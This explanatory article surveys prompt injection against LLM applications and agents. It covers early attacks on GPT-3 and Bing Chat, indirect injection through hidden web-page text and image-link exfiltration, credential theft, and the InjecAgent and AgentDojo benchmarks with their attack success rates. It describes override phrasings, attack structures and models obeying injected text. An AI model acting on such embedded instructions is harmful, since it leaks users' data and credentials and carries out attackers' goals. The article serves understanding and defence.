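# Prompt injection as the most researched attack on LLM applications, and credential theft among its outcomes

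## What prompt injection is and how it differs from jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM). The attacker writes an instruction into something the model will read, and the model follows it against the wishes of the user or the company running the software. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white text to a CV, telling any program that screens applications to rate this one highly. A recruiter won't notice the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the CV and may well follow it.

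An LLM application can be a simple chatbot or an agent, in which the model chooses and calls tools in a loop, reading each result before the next step. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) publishes a list of the most critical risks to LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents are still fairly few.

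### How an agent handles a request

Take an office assistant that can open a company's files and send email. A user asks it to summarise a report from a supplier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the work of an agent into six steps, which in this case would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, go into the model's input, and the user's request goes in after them.
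2. In some applications a search then adds passages from a store of documents, so that the model has relevant material to work from.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do.
4. The model produces a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, here "open file" and the name of the report.
5. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool.
6. The result, here the full text of the report, goes into the model's input, and the loop begins again.

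Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only outputs text. When that text is a tool call, the software around the model (the harness) executes the call, appends the output to the earlier prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page the agent opened in the second round is still in the input in the twentieth, unless Codex has condensed the conversation because it grew too long.

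A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (word fragments, which it processes as numbers) in one call. "Context window" means this limit or, more loosely, the text the model is given in that call.

### One sequence, and labels that may not hold

Everything in the six steps ends up in that one sequence. A conventional program can take commands through one interface and data through another, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent keeps inputs from every source in a single context. They count the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. Tool results are untrusted, since anyone who can edit a web page or send an email can write them, and the document store falls somewhere in between.

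Developers use delimiters or tags to mark where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins. In Codex, every item carries a role, with system text ranked highest, followed by developer text, user text, and the model's own earlier messages. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence. The model learns in training to give them weight, and no separate mechanism checks that it does.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on role tags. They built "role probes", simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in five different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then examined the users' messages from 200 real conversations, once under the correct user tag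 and once under the tag for tool output. If tags determined the role, the "user" reading should have dropped to about zero under the tool tag. In four open models it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the "tool" reading never went above 20%. The models apparently assigned roles mostly by how the text sounded.

The tags had some effect. In one model the "user" reading was 99.7% under the right tag and 87.6% under the wrong one. But the boundary they create is weak, and this seems to matter in practice. Ye and colleagues grouped 1,000 attempts to make an agent send away a file by how strongly the request registered as user text. In the lowest group 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 70% in the highest. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might keep the roles further apart.

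When a model resists an injection in a test, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have identified the text as tool output and treated it as data, or it may have resisted because the request resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think the second explanation mostly holds for current models. If they are right, an attacker who finds an unfamiliar wording has a good chance of succeeding even against a model with excellent test scores.

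### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user and types the instruction in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this as a user adding instructions to the developer's more trusted ones. In the usual example, a user gets a translation app to talk like a pirate.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in content that the application will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. The attacker never interacts with the application directly, but needs what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to change material that ends up in the model's input. The attack often harms the primary user.

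Prompt injection can even happen without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts begun in 2022, Simon Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of his software projects. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved a page of release notes containing a sample command that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil, and the chatbot's model followed that instruction.

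An application cannot simply refuse every instruction it finds in a document, because the user may want those instructions followed. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user has asked for a summary, the sentence is data. The agent might mention it, but emailing the report would be unauthorised. If the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks, the agent should send the report, and merely describing the sentence would fail the task. The wording is identical in both cases, so a filter that looks only at the wording cannot tell them apart.

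The sender of a request can matter as much as its content. An email asking for details of a share offering is routine from a colleague but alarming from a stranger. Chang and colleagues therefore classify each injection together with the user's task and the surrounding system, along nine dimensions. Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem in how researchers test defences. Most benchmarks use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, so a defence can score well by making the agent disregard whatever it reads along the way. But real users often ask an agent to act on what it reads, such as by following a configuration file or choosing between two actions based on a page's contents.

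### Jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. It targets the model's safety training, and the attacker is the user, who wants the output. Prompt injection targets the application, and the victim is usually the application's user or operator.

Prompt injections and jailbreaks also differ in the requests they contain. A request to forward some sales figures is ordinary, and safety training gives a model no reason to refuse it. The only problem is that the wrong person made it. Willison therefore argued in March 2024 that a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a childhood memory but miss the request for sales figures. He calls an attack prompt injection only if the application combines trusted and untrusted text. He also thinks the most common damage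 from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, while the damage from an injection depends on what the application can access.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many developers put safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has performed a direct injection and a jailbreak at once. Attackers can also use jailbreaking techniques to get an injected instruction past a model's defences.

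Usage is messier still. Willison suspected by 2024 that it was too late to rescue the distinction. Even specialists have wavered: Sander Schulhoff, a prompt injection researcher, wrote in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that a discussion on X, involving Willison and others, had changed his mind about it. Research papers draw the line in different places:

- NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, but then lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection as well.
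- Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injection, namely those in which the user's text imitates a more privileged role.
- Wang and colleagues left papers on jailbreaking agents out of their survey.
- Chang and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to indirect injection.

OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases it, is wider than any of these. It covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Counts of papers or incidents will vary considerably with the definition used.

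### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it, and may obtain the database's entire contents. According to NIST, LLM applications have a similar flaw because they also receive data and instructions through the same channel.

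In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It warns against expecting prompt injection to have a fix like SQL injection's, as many engineers do because the two attacks have similar causes. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection. The developer writes the command in advance with gaps in it, and the visitor's text is sent separately as values for the gaps. The database treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as part of the command.

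A model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and in David C's words "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer some instructions to others, or marking the data sections more clearly, can lower the odds of a successful attack. But these measures do not give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

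The example of the report and the address suggests a further obstacle. A parameterised query works because the developer knows beforehand which part is the command and which part is the value. With an assistant, this may not be settled until the user makes a request, and it can change with the next one. Even a model that separated its channels perfectly would need some way to decide when the user wants it to follow an instruction from the data channel.

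David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers an LLM "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting what the system can do when the trick works, using ordinary software checks that don't depend on the model. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without an LLM for that job. His advice reflects a worry about repeating the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases already sat behind a great many websites. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

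### What an attacker can gain

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it damages: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and actions stay correct), and availability (the service stays usable). Indirect injection can damage all three, and NIST gives examples of each. An injected instruction can damage confidentiality by making an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker. It can damage integrity by making a chatbot summarize a source falsely or making an agent do the attacker's task. It can damage availability by making the model do a long, pointless task before it answers, so that the service becomes too slow to use.

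Among the secrets within an application's reach, credentials deserve separate treatment. A credential proves identity or grants access, and an LLM application may hold or be able to reach several kinds:

- A password, or an email that allows someone to reset one.
- An API key, a long string that one program presents to another company's service, often with a bill attached.
- A session cookie, which a website leaves in the browser after a login so that the next page does not ask for the password again.
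- An access token, which lets an application act within a user's account, for instance to read a calendar or send mail.

Many keys, cookies and tokens are bearer tokens in effect: they work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity.

A credential's exposure to prompt injection depends partly on where it is stored. Codex authenticates itself to OpenAI's servers through a header on each web request, as Bolin explains, and the model does not read that header. But developers also keep keys in plain text files on their own machines, where an agent that can run commands can open them. In one test, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded such a file to a remote server. Browser agents raise the same issue with logged-in accounts. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information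 security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed credentials among the things attackers would try to extract. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Stuckey recommended a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials, for tasks that don't require an account.

Stealing a credential breaches confidentiality, as stealing any secret does. Unlike a leaked sales figure, however, a working access token also lets the thief alter records or lock the owner out. The thief can do this later, from another computer, when the agent is no longer running.

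## 2022 to 2023: from users overriding chatbots to instructions hidden in web pages

### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, failing to translate an English passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt instead, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain directions meant to trick GPT-3 and that GPT-3 must not follow them, but it still did.

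Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after the first examples. He modeled it on SQL injection, because developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining users' text to their own instructions. He hoped for a similar fix, an interface that would take instructions and data separately. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought such separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing LLM architecture.

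Other remedies failed quickly too. Goodside tried presenting the passage as a quoted string of data, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it. Some people suggested asking a second model whether an attack had taken place. Marco Buono showed that the attacker can also use the text to tell the second model to report nothing. On 16 September, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection", although he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks.

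By then Twitter users could try such attacks on a real bot, which a recruitment startup had released on 15 September. It used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. People got it to threaten the president and to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

Others had noticed the attack before Goodside and Willison made it widely known. The company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, as it explained that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 13 May, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible on services built around GPT-3. Willison (2025) now credits that user with coining the term.

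### Hijacking a goal and leaking a prompt

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) measured how often such attacks worked. It tested two kinds of attack on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, each standing in for a small application. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model abandon its task and print a string of the attacker's choice. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to extract the application's instructions, which may contain business rules or security measures.

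The PromptInject software assembled attacks from interchangeable parts, so the researchers could change one part at a time. One part told the model to ignore the earlier text, another was a row of characters separating the attack from that text, and a third was the string to print. On text-davinci-002, the newest GPT-3 model tested, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time in the main configuration, and prompt leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time.

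Small changes to the prompts had a large effect on success rates. Goal hijacking succeeded 43.6% of the time without the row of characters and 58.6% with ten of them. A plain request to print the instructions succeeded only 2.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% when it was disguised as a request for spell-checking. The content of the string also mattered. Attacks using a harmless string succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 49.3% for two hateful ones.

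Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. The attack success rate rose from 13.8% for the weakest of the five models to 58.6% for text-davinci-002. A plausible explanation is that models better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions. But the trend was uneven, with most of the rise occurring between two versions of the same model (30.5% and 58.6%), and five models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

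Others soon had more success at leaking prompts. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, reports a later experiment in which five hand-written prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model and dataset tested. The survey still described prompt injection as a way of extracting or manipulating a system prompt, as most early work did, with the user as the attacker and the developer as the victim.

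### Users against commercial products

The best-known case of a leaked prompt involved Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Right after its launch in February 2023, the Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to print what appeared to be its rules. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* lists several of them, including one against revealing its codename, Sydney. The text that Willison (2023) reproduced also included an instruction to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Like Goodside's warning, this instruction failed to stop the attack.

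The Decoder cautioned that the model might have made the rules up, but the codename was real. Fortune (2023) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson saying that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature the company had begun testing in India in late 2020.

It was less clear how many ordinary products had the same weakness. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) first tried the known techniques on ten commercial applications, with little success. Two chatbots answered the added questions, which is a chatbot's normal job. A coding assistant printed the requested phrase inside web code, which was also close to its normal job.

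Some of the other applications resisted because they treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse. A service for weighing decisions, for example, analysed the pros and cons of the attack text. Others accepted or displayed only certain formats, or worked in several steps with a time limit, so a manipulated answer never reached the screen.

Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a tool that constructs an attack in three parts. The framework component resembles ordinary input, so that the application behaves normally. The separator makes the earlier text seem finished, so that the model treats what follows as a new request instead of more data. The disruptor contains the request itself, worded to suit the application's output format. HouYi infers an application's purpose from its documentation and sample answers, and uses a second model to evaluate each response so that it can revise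 the attack.

They ran HouYi on 36 applications, including the original ten, and found 31 vulnerable (86%). Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including the note-taking service Notion, which had over 20 million users. Of the five applications not found vulnerable, three used models specialised for a narrow task, one processed the model's output heavily before showing it, and one combined the model with a text-to-speech system.

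An application counted as vulnerable if any one of five types of request succeeded, some of them mild, such as getting a writing tool to produce a sorting program. HouYi extracted prompts from only 13 of the 31, partly because many of the others had no conventional prompt to leak. The losses fell on the vendors, because a competitor could copy a product from its prompt and users could run up the vendor's bill. Liu and colleagues estimated that users running up the bill could cost one free service, Parea, $259 a day.

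### When the attacker is someone else

HouYi appeared in June 2023, and its tests deliberately excluded attacks through outside content. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) had already studied those attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". In their threat model, the attacker only has to plant text where the application is likely to retrieve it, and the application then does so when a user asks an ordinary question. They consider a model's processing of untrusted outside material analogous to running a stranger's code.

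They described several ways of delivering the text:

- The attacker can leave it in a public place, such as a web page, a social media post or a code repository, and use search engine optimisation to get it retrieved.
- The attacker can send it, for instance in an email that an assistant or spam filter will process.
- The attacker can trick users into pasting it in themselves, by adding it to text they copy from a website.
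- To avoid notice, a short injection can direct the model to a longer one elsewhere. The attacker can also encode the text or place it in an image.

The targets ranged from a named individual to anyone who searched for a certain topic, and included automated systems with no person watching.

Greshake and colleagues tested three kinds of system. They built a mock chat application on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, and gave it tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email and storing notes. These tools returned only prepared content and could not contact real systems. They also attacked Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. They stored the pages for this attack on their own computers so that the public would not encounter them. The third system was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

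| Type of harm | What the injected text achieved | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxed users into giving their real name and offered a link that would pass it to the attacker | Bing Chat, mock application |
| Fraud | The chatbot announced a free gift card and asked users to verify their account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot recommended links of the attacker's choice | Bing Chat |
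| Malware | An email assistant forwarded the injection to the user's contacts | Mock application |
| Intrusion | The model fetched new orders from the attacker's server, or saved the injection in its notes and followed it again in a later session | Mock application |
| Intrusion | Comments in an imported package altered code suggestions | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot summarised sources falsely, denied that Einstein won a Nobel Prize and refused to draw on the *New York Times* | Bing Chat |
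| Loss of availability | The chatbot timed out, gave empty answers or searched for garbled terms | Bing Chat |

The Bing Chat tests also exposed a gap in Microsoft's filtering. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but it followed the same kind of text when that text came from a web page.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often they worked, because a conversation can develop in too many ways. They left that to later research. They reported that their injections were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The injections worked least well on Copilot, where they lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

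More capable models probably helped the attacker. The first version of the work, *More than you've asked for*, published in February 2023, covered only mock applications on text-davinci-003. That model often failed to ask for the user's name or to send it on, unless the injection also made it copy the command into its own replies. Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could keep trying to get the name over several turns.

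### Personal data and credentials

In one Bing Chat session, a researcher played a journalist who had asked only about the weather. The injected text told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but not how. The chatbot asked about the user's plans, then their job, then whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code supposedly generated from the name. Greshake and colleagues thought a government might use such an attack to identify journalists or whistleblowers.

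They listed credentials among the data that indirect injection could steal, and described two ways to steal them. The chatbot could ask for a password and pass it on inside a link, or it could send the user to a fake login page. Both methods depended on deceiving the user, but they expected that attacks on assistants with access to email and personal data could work without deceiving anyone. The gift card test showed the lure for such a theft, but they did not report collecting a working credential.

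Within months, researchers had found attacks that required less human action. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on a security blog, describes how text on a web page, even in a comment or an advertisement, could make the chatbot include an image in its answer. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and contained data from the conversation. The browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without a click from the user. Willison (2023) reported in December that Greshake and the security company PromptArmor had used the same image technique against Writer, a business writing tool. Asking Writer to summarise a malicious web page could send passages from the user's private documents to the attacker.

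### Why indirect injection changed the discussion

In 2022, people who tricked chatbots were usually attacking their own sessions. The Bing Chat demonstration showed that users could become victims without doing anything unusual. According to Greshake's demonstration page, a user only had to have the malicious page open in the browser while chatting, even if they never asked about it. The injected text was set at font size zero. Willison (2023) called letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

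Instructions hidden in web pages also required a different defence. A developer can ban an abusive user or filter what people type, but neither measure covers the pages by strangers that a search assistant has to read. According to Greshake, Microsoft responded at the time by stopping Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's web domain, where the demonstration was hosted, but an attacker could have put the same text on any other site.

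### What still holds in 2026

The success rates from this period are out of date. Perez and Ribeiro tested models that are several generations old, and Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that some of their findings would soon stop being reproducible. Better models also appeared easier to hijack, but that pattern may not hold for newer models because developers have trained them on examples of these attacks.

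The underlying weakness remains, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still traces prompt injection to instructions and untrusted data sharing the same context. The threat model of Greshake and colleagues still applies, and it fits agents better than the chatbots available at the time, because agents read more outside material and can act on it.

The old method of hiding the text was still in use well after 2023. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT by a researcher named Bargury, who shared a Google Drive document that looked like a company's policy on meetings. The document contained 300 words of instructions for the model, in white text at font size one.

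## 2023 to 2024: a formal definition and the first benchmarks

By the middle of 2023, researchers had hijacked many LLM applications, but their results were hard to compare because each team measured success in its own way or not at all. A formal definition that made attacks easier to count appeared in October 2023. Two benchmarks for agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, followed in 2024, and researchers still use both.

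### A definition built on two tasks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe the attack in terms of two tasks, each consisting of an instruction and some data. The user wants the application to do the target task, and the attacker wants it to do the injected task. A prompt injection attack changes the data of the target task so that the application does the injected task instead. This is a different team from the one that built HouYi, although both first authors are called Liu.

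Their running example is a program that screens CVs for an employer who wants three years of experience with PyTorch, a machine learning library. The applicant has only one year.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | The model; *f*(*p*) is its response to a prompt *p* | The model behind the screening program |
| ⊕ | Joins two pieces of text end to end | |
| *s*ᵗ | Target instruction | Does this applicant have at least three years of experience with PyTorch? Answer yes or no |
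| *x*ᵗ | Target data | The text of the CV |
| *s*ᵉ | Injected instruction | An order to print a word |
| *x*ᵉ | Injected data | The word "yes" |
| *A* | The attack, a function that produces the compromised data | The applicant's way of editing the CV |
| *x̃* | Compromised data | The edited CV |

Without an attack, the program returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ), which should be "no". The attack turns the clean CV into a compromised one:

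*x̃* = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)

In the simplest version, *A* just adds the injected instruction and data to the end of the CV:

*x̃* = *x*ᵗ ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ

The program builds its prompt as usual, *p* = *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*, so the model reads the employer's question, then the CV, then the applicant's extra line. If the attack works, *f*(*p*) is "yes", which looks to the employer like an ordinary answer.

Neither *s*ᵗ nor *f* is an input to *A*. The applicant doesn't need to know the exact question or which model will read the CV, and only has to guess that "yes" would be a good answer.

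Other known attacks fit the same formula and differ in what *A* puts between the CV and the injected instruction. This can be a special character such as a line break (*c*), a statement that the earlier instructions no longer apply (*i*), or a fake answer to the target task (*r*), which makes that task look finished. Liu and colleagues also combined all three:

*x̃* = *x*ᵗ ⊕ *c* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *i* ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ

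The definition is narrower than common usage. It assumes the attacker can change the data but not the instruction, so it excludes a user who attacks the system prompt by typing into the application. It also assumes that instructions and data are clearly separate, which doesn't fit well when a user has told an assistant to follow any instructions in a document.

### Testing the definition on ten models

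Because the definition specifies what the attacker wants, researchers can measure whether an attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues took seven language tasks, including spam detection, sentiment analysis and summarisation, used each as both target and injected task, and tested all 49 combinations on ten models. For each combination, they sampled 100 pairs of target and injected examples. When the two tasks were the same, they chose examples with different correct answers, because otherwise a correct answer to the user's question would have looked like a successful attack.

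Their main measure is the attack success value (ASV), the model's average score on the injected task while under attack:

ASV = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)), *y*ᵉ] over the sampled pairs

Here *y*ᵉ is the correct answer to the injected task, and *M* is a score between 0 and 1. For a task like spam detection, *M* is 1 if the model's answer matches *y*ᵉ and 0 if it doesn't.

ASV is misleading when the model scores low on the injected task even without an attack. GPT-4 scored only 0.41 on summarisation when asked directly, because for that task *M* measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The researchers therefore added a matching rate, which replaces *y*ᵉ with *f*(*s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ), the model's answer when given the injected task directly. With summarisation as both target and injected task, GPT-4's ASV was also 0.41, about as high as it could be, and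 its matching rate was 0.83.

On GPT-4, the average ASV was 0.62 for the simplest attack and 0.75 for the combined one, even though the model received the instruction as system text and the data as user text. Across all ten models, the combined attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of 0.63), as Perez and Ribeiro had found with five older models. The team also tested ten defences and considered none sufficient.

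### InjecAgent: from wrong answers to harmful actions

In these experiments a successful attack produced the wrong text, but a successful attack on an agent can make it unlock a door or empty an account. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for indirect injection against agents with tools.

InjecAgent combines each of 17 user cases, in which someone makes a request such as asking for a dentist's reviews, with each of 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 tests. GPT-4 drafted the cases and the researchers corrected them by hand. About 30% of the drafted attacks lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. An agent would have stopped to ask for the missing detail, and the test would have wrongly counted this as resisting the attack.

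The attacker cases are of two kinds:

- **Direct harm (30 cases).** One tool call does the damage, for example by transferring money, unlocking the front door or moving private files to a less protected folder.
- **Data stealing (32 cases).** The agent has to fetch something private, such as medical records or saved payment methods, and then email it to the attacker.

Each test starts partway through the agent's loop, as if the agent had already called the right tool for the user. The agent receives a prepared result in which the attacker's instruction replaces a review or a note. In a direct harm case, the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool. In a data stealing case, the agent must first call the tool that fetches the data. GPT-4 generates a plausible result for that call, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends the data off.

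Zhan and colleagues ran every test twice, the second time adding a fixed sentence before the attacker's instruction to tell the model to disregard everything else. They tested "prompted" agents, which learn about their tools from a long prompt, and "fine-tuned" agents, which used two OpenAI models with extra training in calling tools. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for some of the 2024 agents. The rates exclude responses too garbled to classify.

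| Agent | Direct harm | Data stealing | All tests | All tests, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 14.7 | 31.9 | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 2.9 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Claude 2, prompted | 7.5 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 91.9 | 80.4 | 86.9 | 88.2 |

The added sentence doubled the rate for the prompted GPT-4 but reduced it for Claude 2. Zhan and colleagues suspect that such a sentence can also alert a model to the attack.

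Data-stealing attacks that failed nearly always failed at the first step, when the agent had to fetch the private data. The prompted GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and, once it had the data, sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time. Both fine-tuned models sent it every time they fetched it.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker's text appeared in a field that can hold almost anything, such as the body of a tweet, than in a restricted one, such as the name of a calendar event. Zhan and colleagues think the instruction blends in better in the less restricted fields.

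InjecAgent takes few resources to run, but its test cases are simplified. The attacker's text fills the whole field, with no genuine review around it, and no attack takes more than two steps. The agent also never has to plan or finish the user's task, so the attack success rate doesn't measure whether an agent that resists the attacks is still useful.

### AgentDojo: simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on complete tasks in four simulated workplaces, with 74 tools in total. Each workplace has a state, such as the contents of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, which changes when the agent uses a tool. Parts of that state contain an attacker's text, which the agent comes across while working.

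| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A security case pairs one user task with one injection task from the same workplace. In Banking, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Short programs then inspect the state to check whether the agent completed each task. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

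They report three measures, which have become standard:

- **Benign utility**, often just "utility", is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects from the attack.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

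Take an invented run with five user tasks and four injection tasks. Without an attack the agent completes four of the five user tasks, so its benign utility is 4/5, or 80%. Pairing the tasks gives 20 security cases, which turn out as follows:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agent completes only the user's task | 11 |
| Agent completes both tasks | 2 |
| Agent completes only the attacker's task | 3 |
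| Agent completes neither | 4 |

Utility under attack is 11/20, or 55%. The attack success rate is (2 + 3)/20, or 25%. The two don't add up to 100% because the agent sometimes completes neither task.

The two cases where it completes both tasks cause confusion. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a defence, counts the user's task as a success whether or not the attack also worked, which would raise utility under attack to 13/20, or 65%. These cases also fall outside Liu and colleagues' definition, under which the application does the injected task *instead of* the target task. But they are a natural result of AgentDojo's standard attack, a message written as if it came from the user, with a request for one extra task before the original one. An attacker may well prefer this outcome, since a user who gets what they asked for has less reason to look for a problem.

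### What AgentDojo found in 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were generally easier to attack. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the user tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack, and the attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases. For Command R+, a weaker model from Cohere, the attack succeeded in 1% of cases. But the model completed only 25.4% of the user tasks without an attack, so it probably couldn't have carried out many of an attacker's tasks either. Claude 3 Opus was an exception to the pattern. It completed 66.6% of the user tasks without an attack, and the attack succeeded in 11.3% of cases.

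An attack's success depended heavily on its wording. The sentence that had doubled the attack success rate against GPT-4 in InjecAgent worked only 5.7% of the time against GPT-4o in AgentDojo. Using the correct names for the model and user slightly raised the standard attack's success rate, but using a wrong name cut it by about half.

Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks in the Slack workplace, with goals such as sending a colleague a phishing link, succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code. This was an early hint that models may be less likely to follow injected requests for credentials than most other injected requests.

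### How 2026 models score on these benchmarks

AgentDojo has grown since 2024. The version used in *SecOPD* has 949 security cases, with Workspace up from 240 to 560. Attacks in Workspace tend to fail, so the added cases lower the overall attack success rate. According to *The Agent Knew* (2026), the standard attack succeeded 28.5% of the time against gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The rate was 7% in Workspace, 49% in Travel, 63% in Slack and 64% in Banking. With the 2024 mix of cases, the same rates would average about 39%, assuming attacks succeed as often on the old Workspace cases as on the new ones.

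Even so, some newer models resist prompt injection far better than those of 2024. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on subsets of AgentDojo. Attacks placed in a tool's output never succeeded against GPT-5.4 and succeeded 8.8% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, compared with an average of about 53% against GPT-4o.

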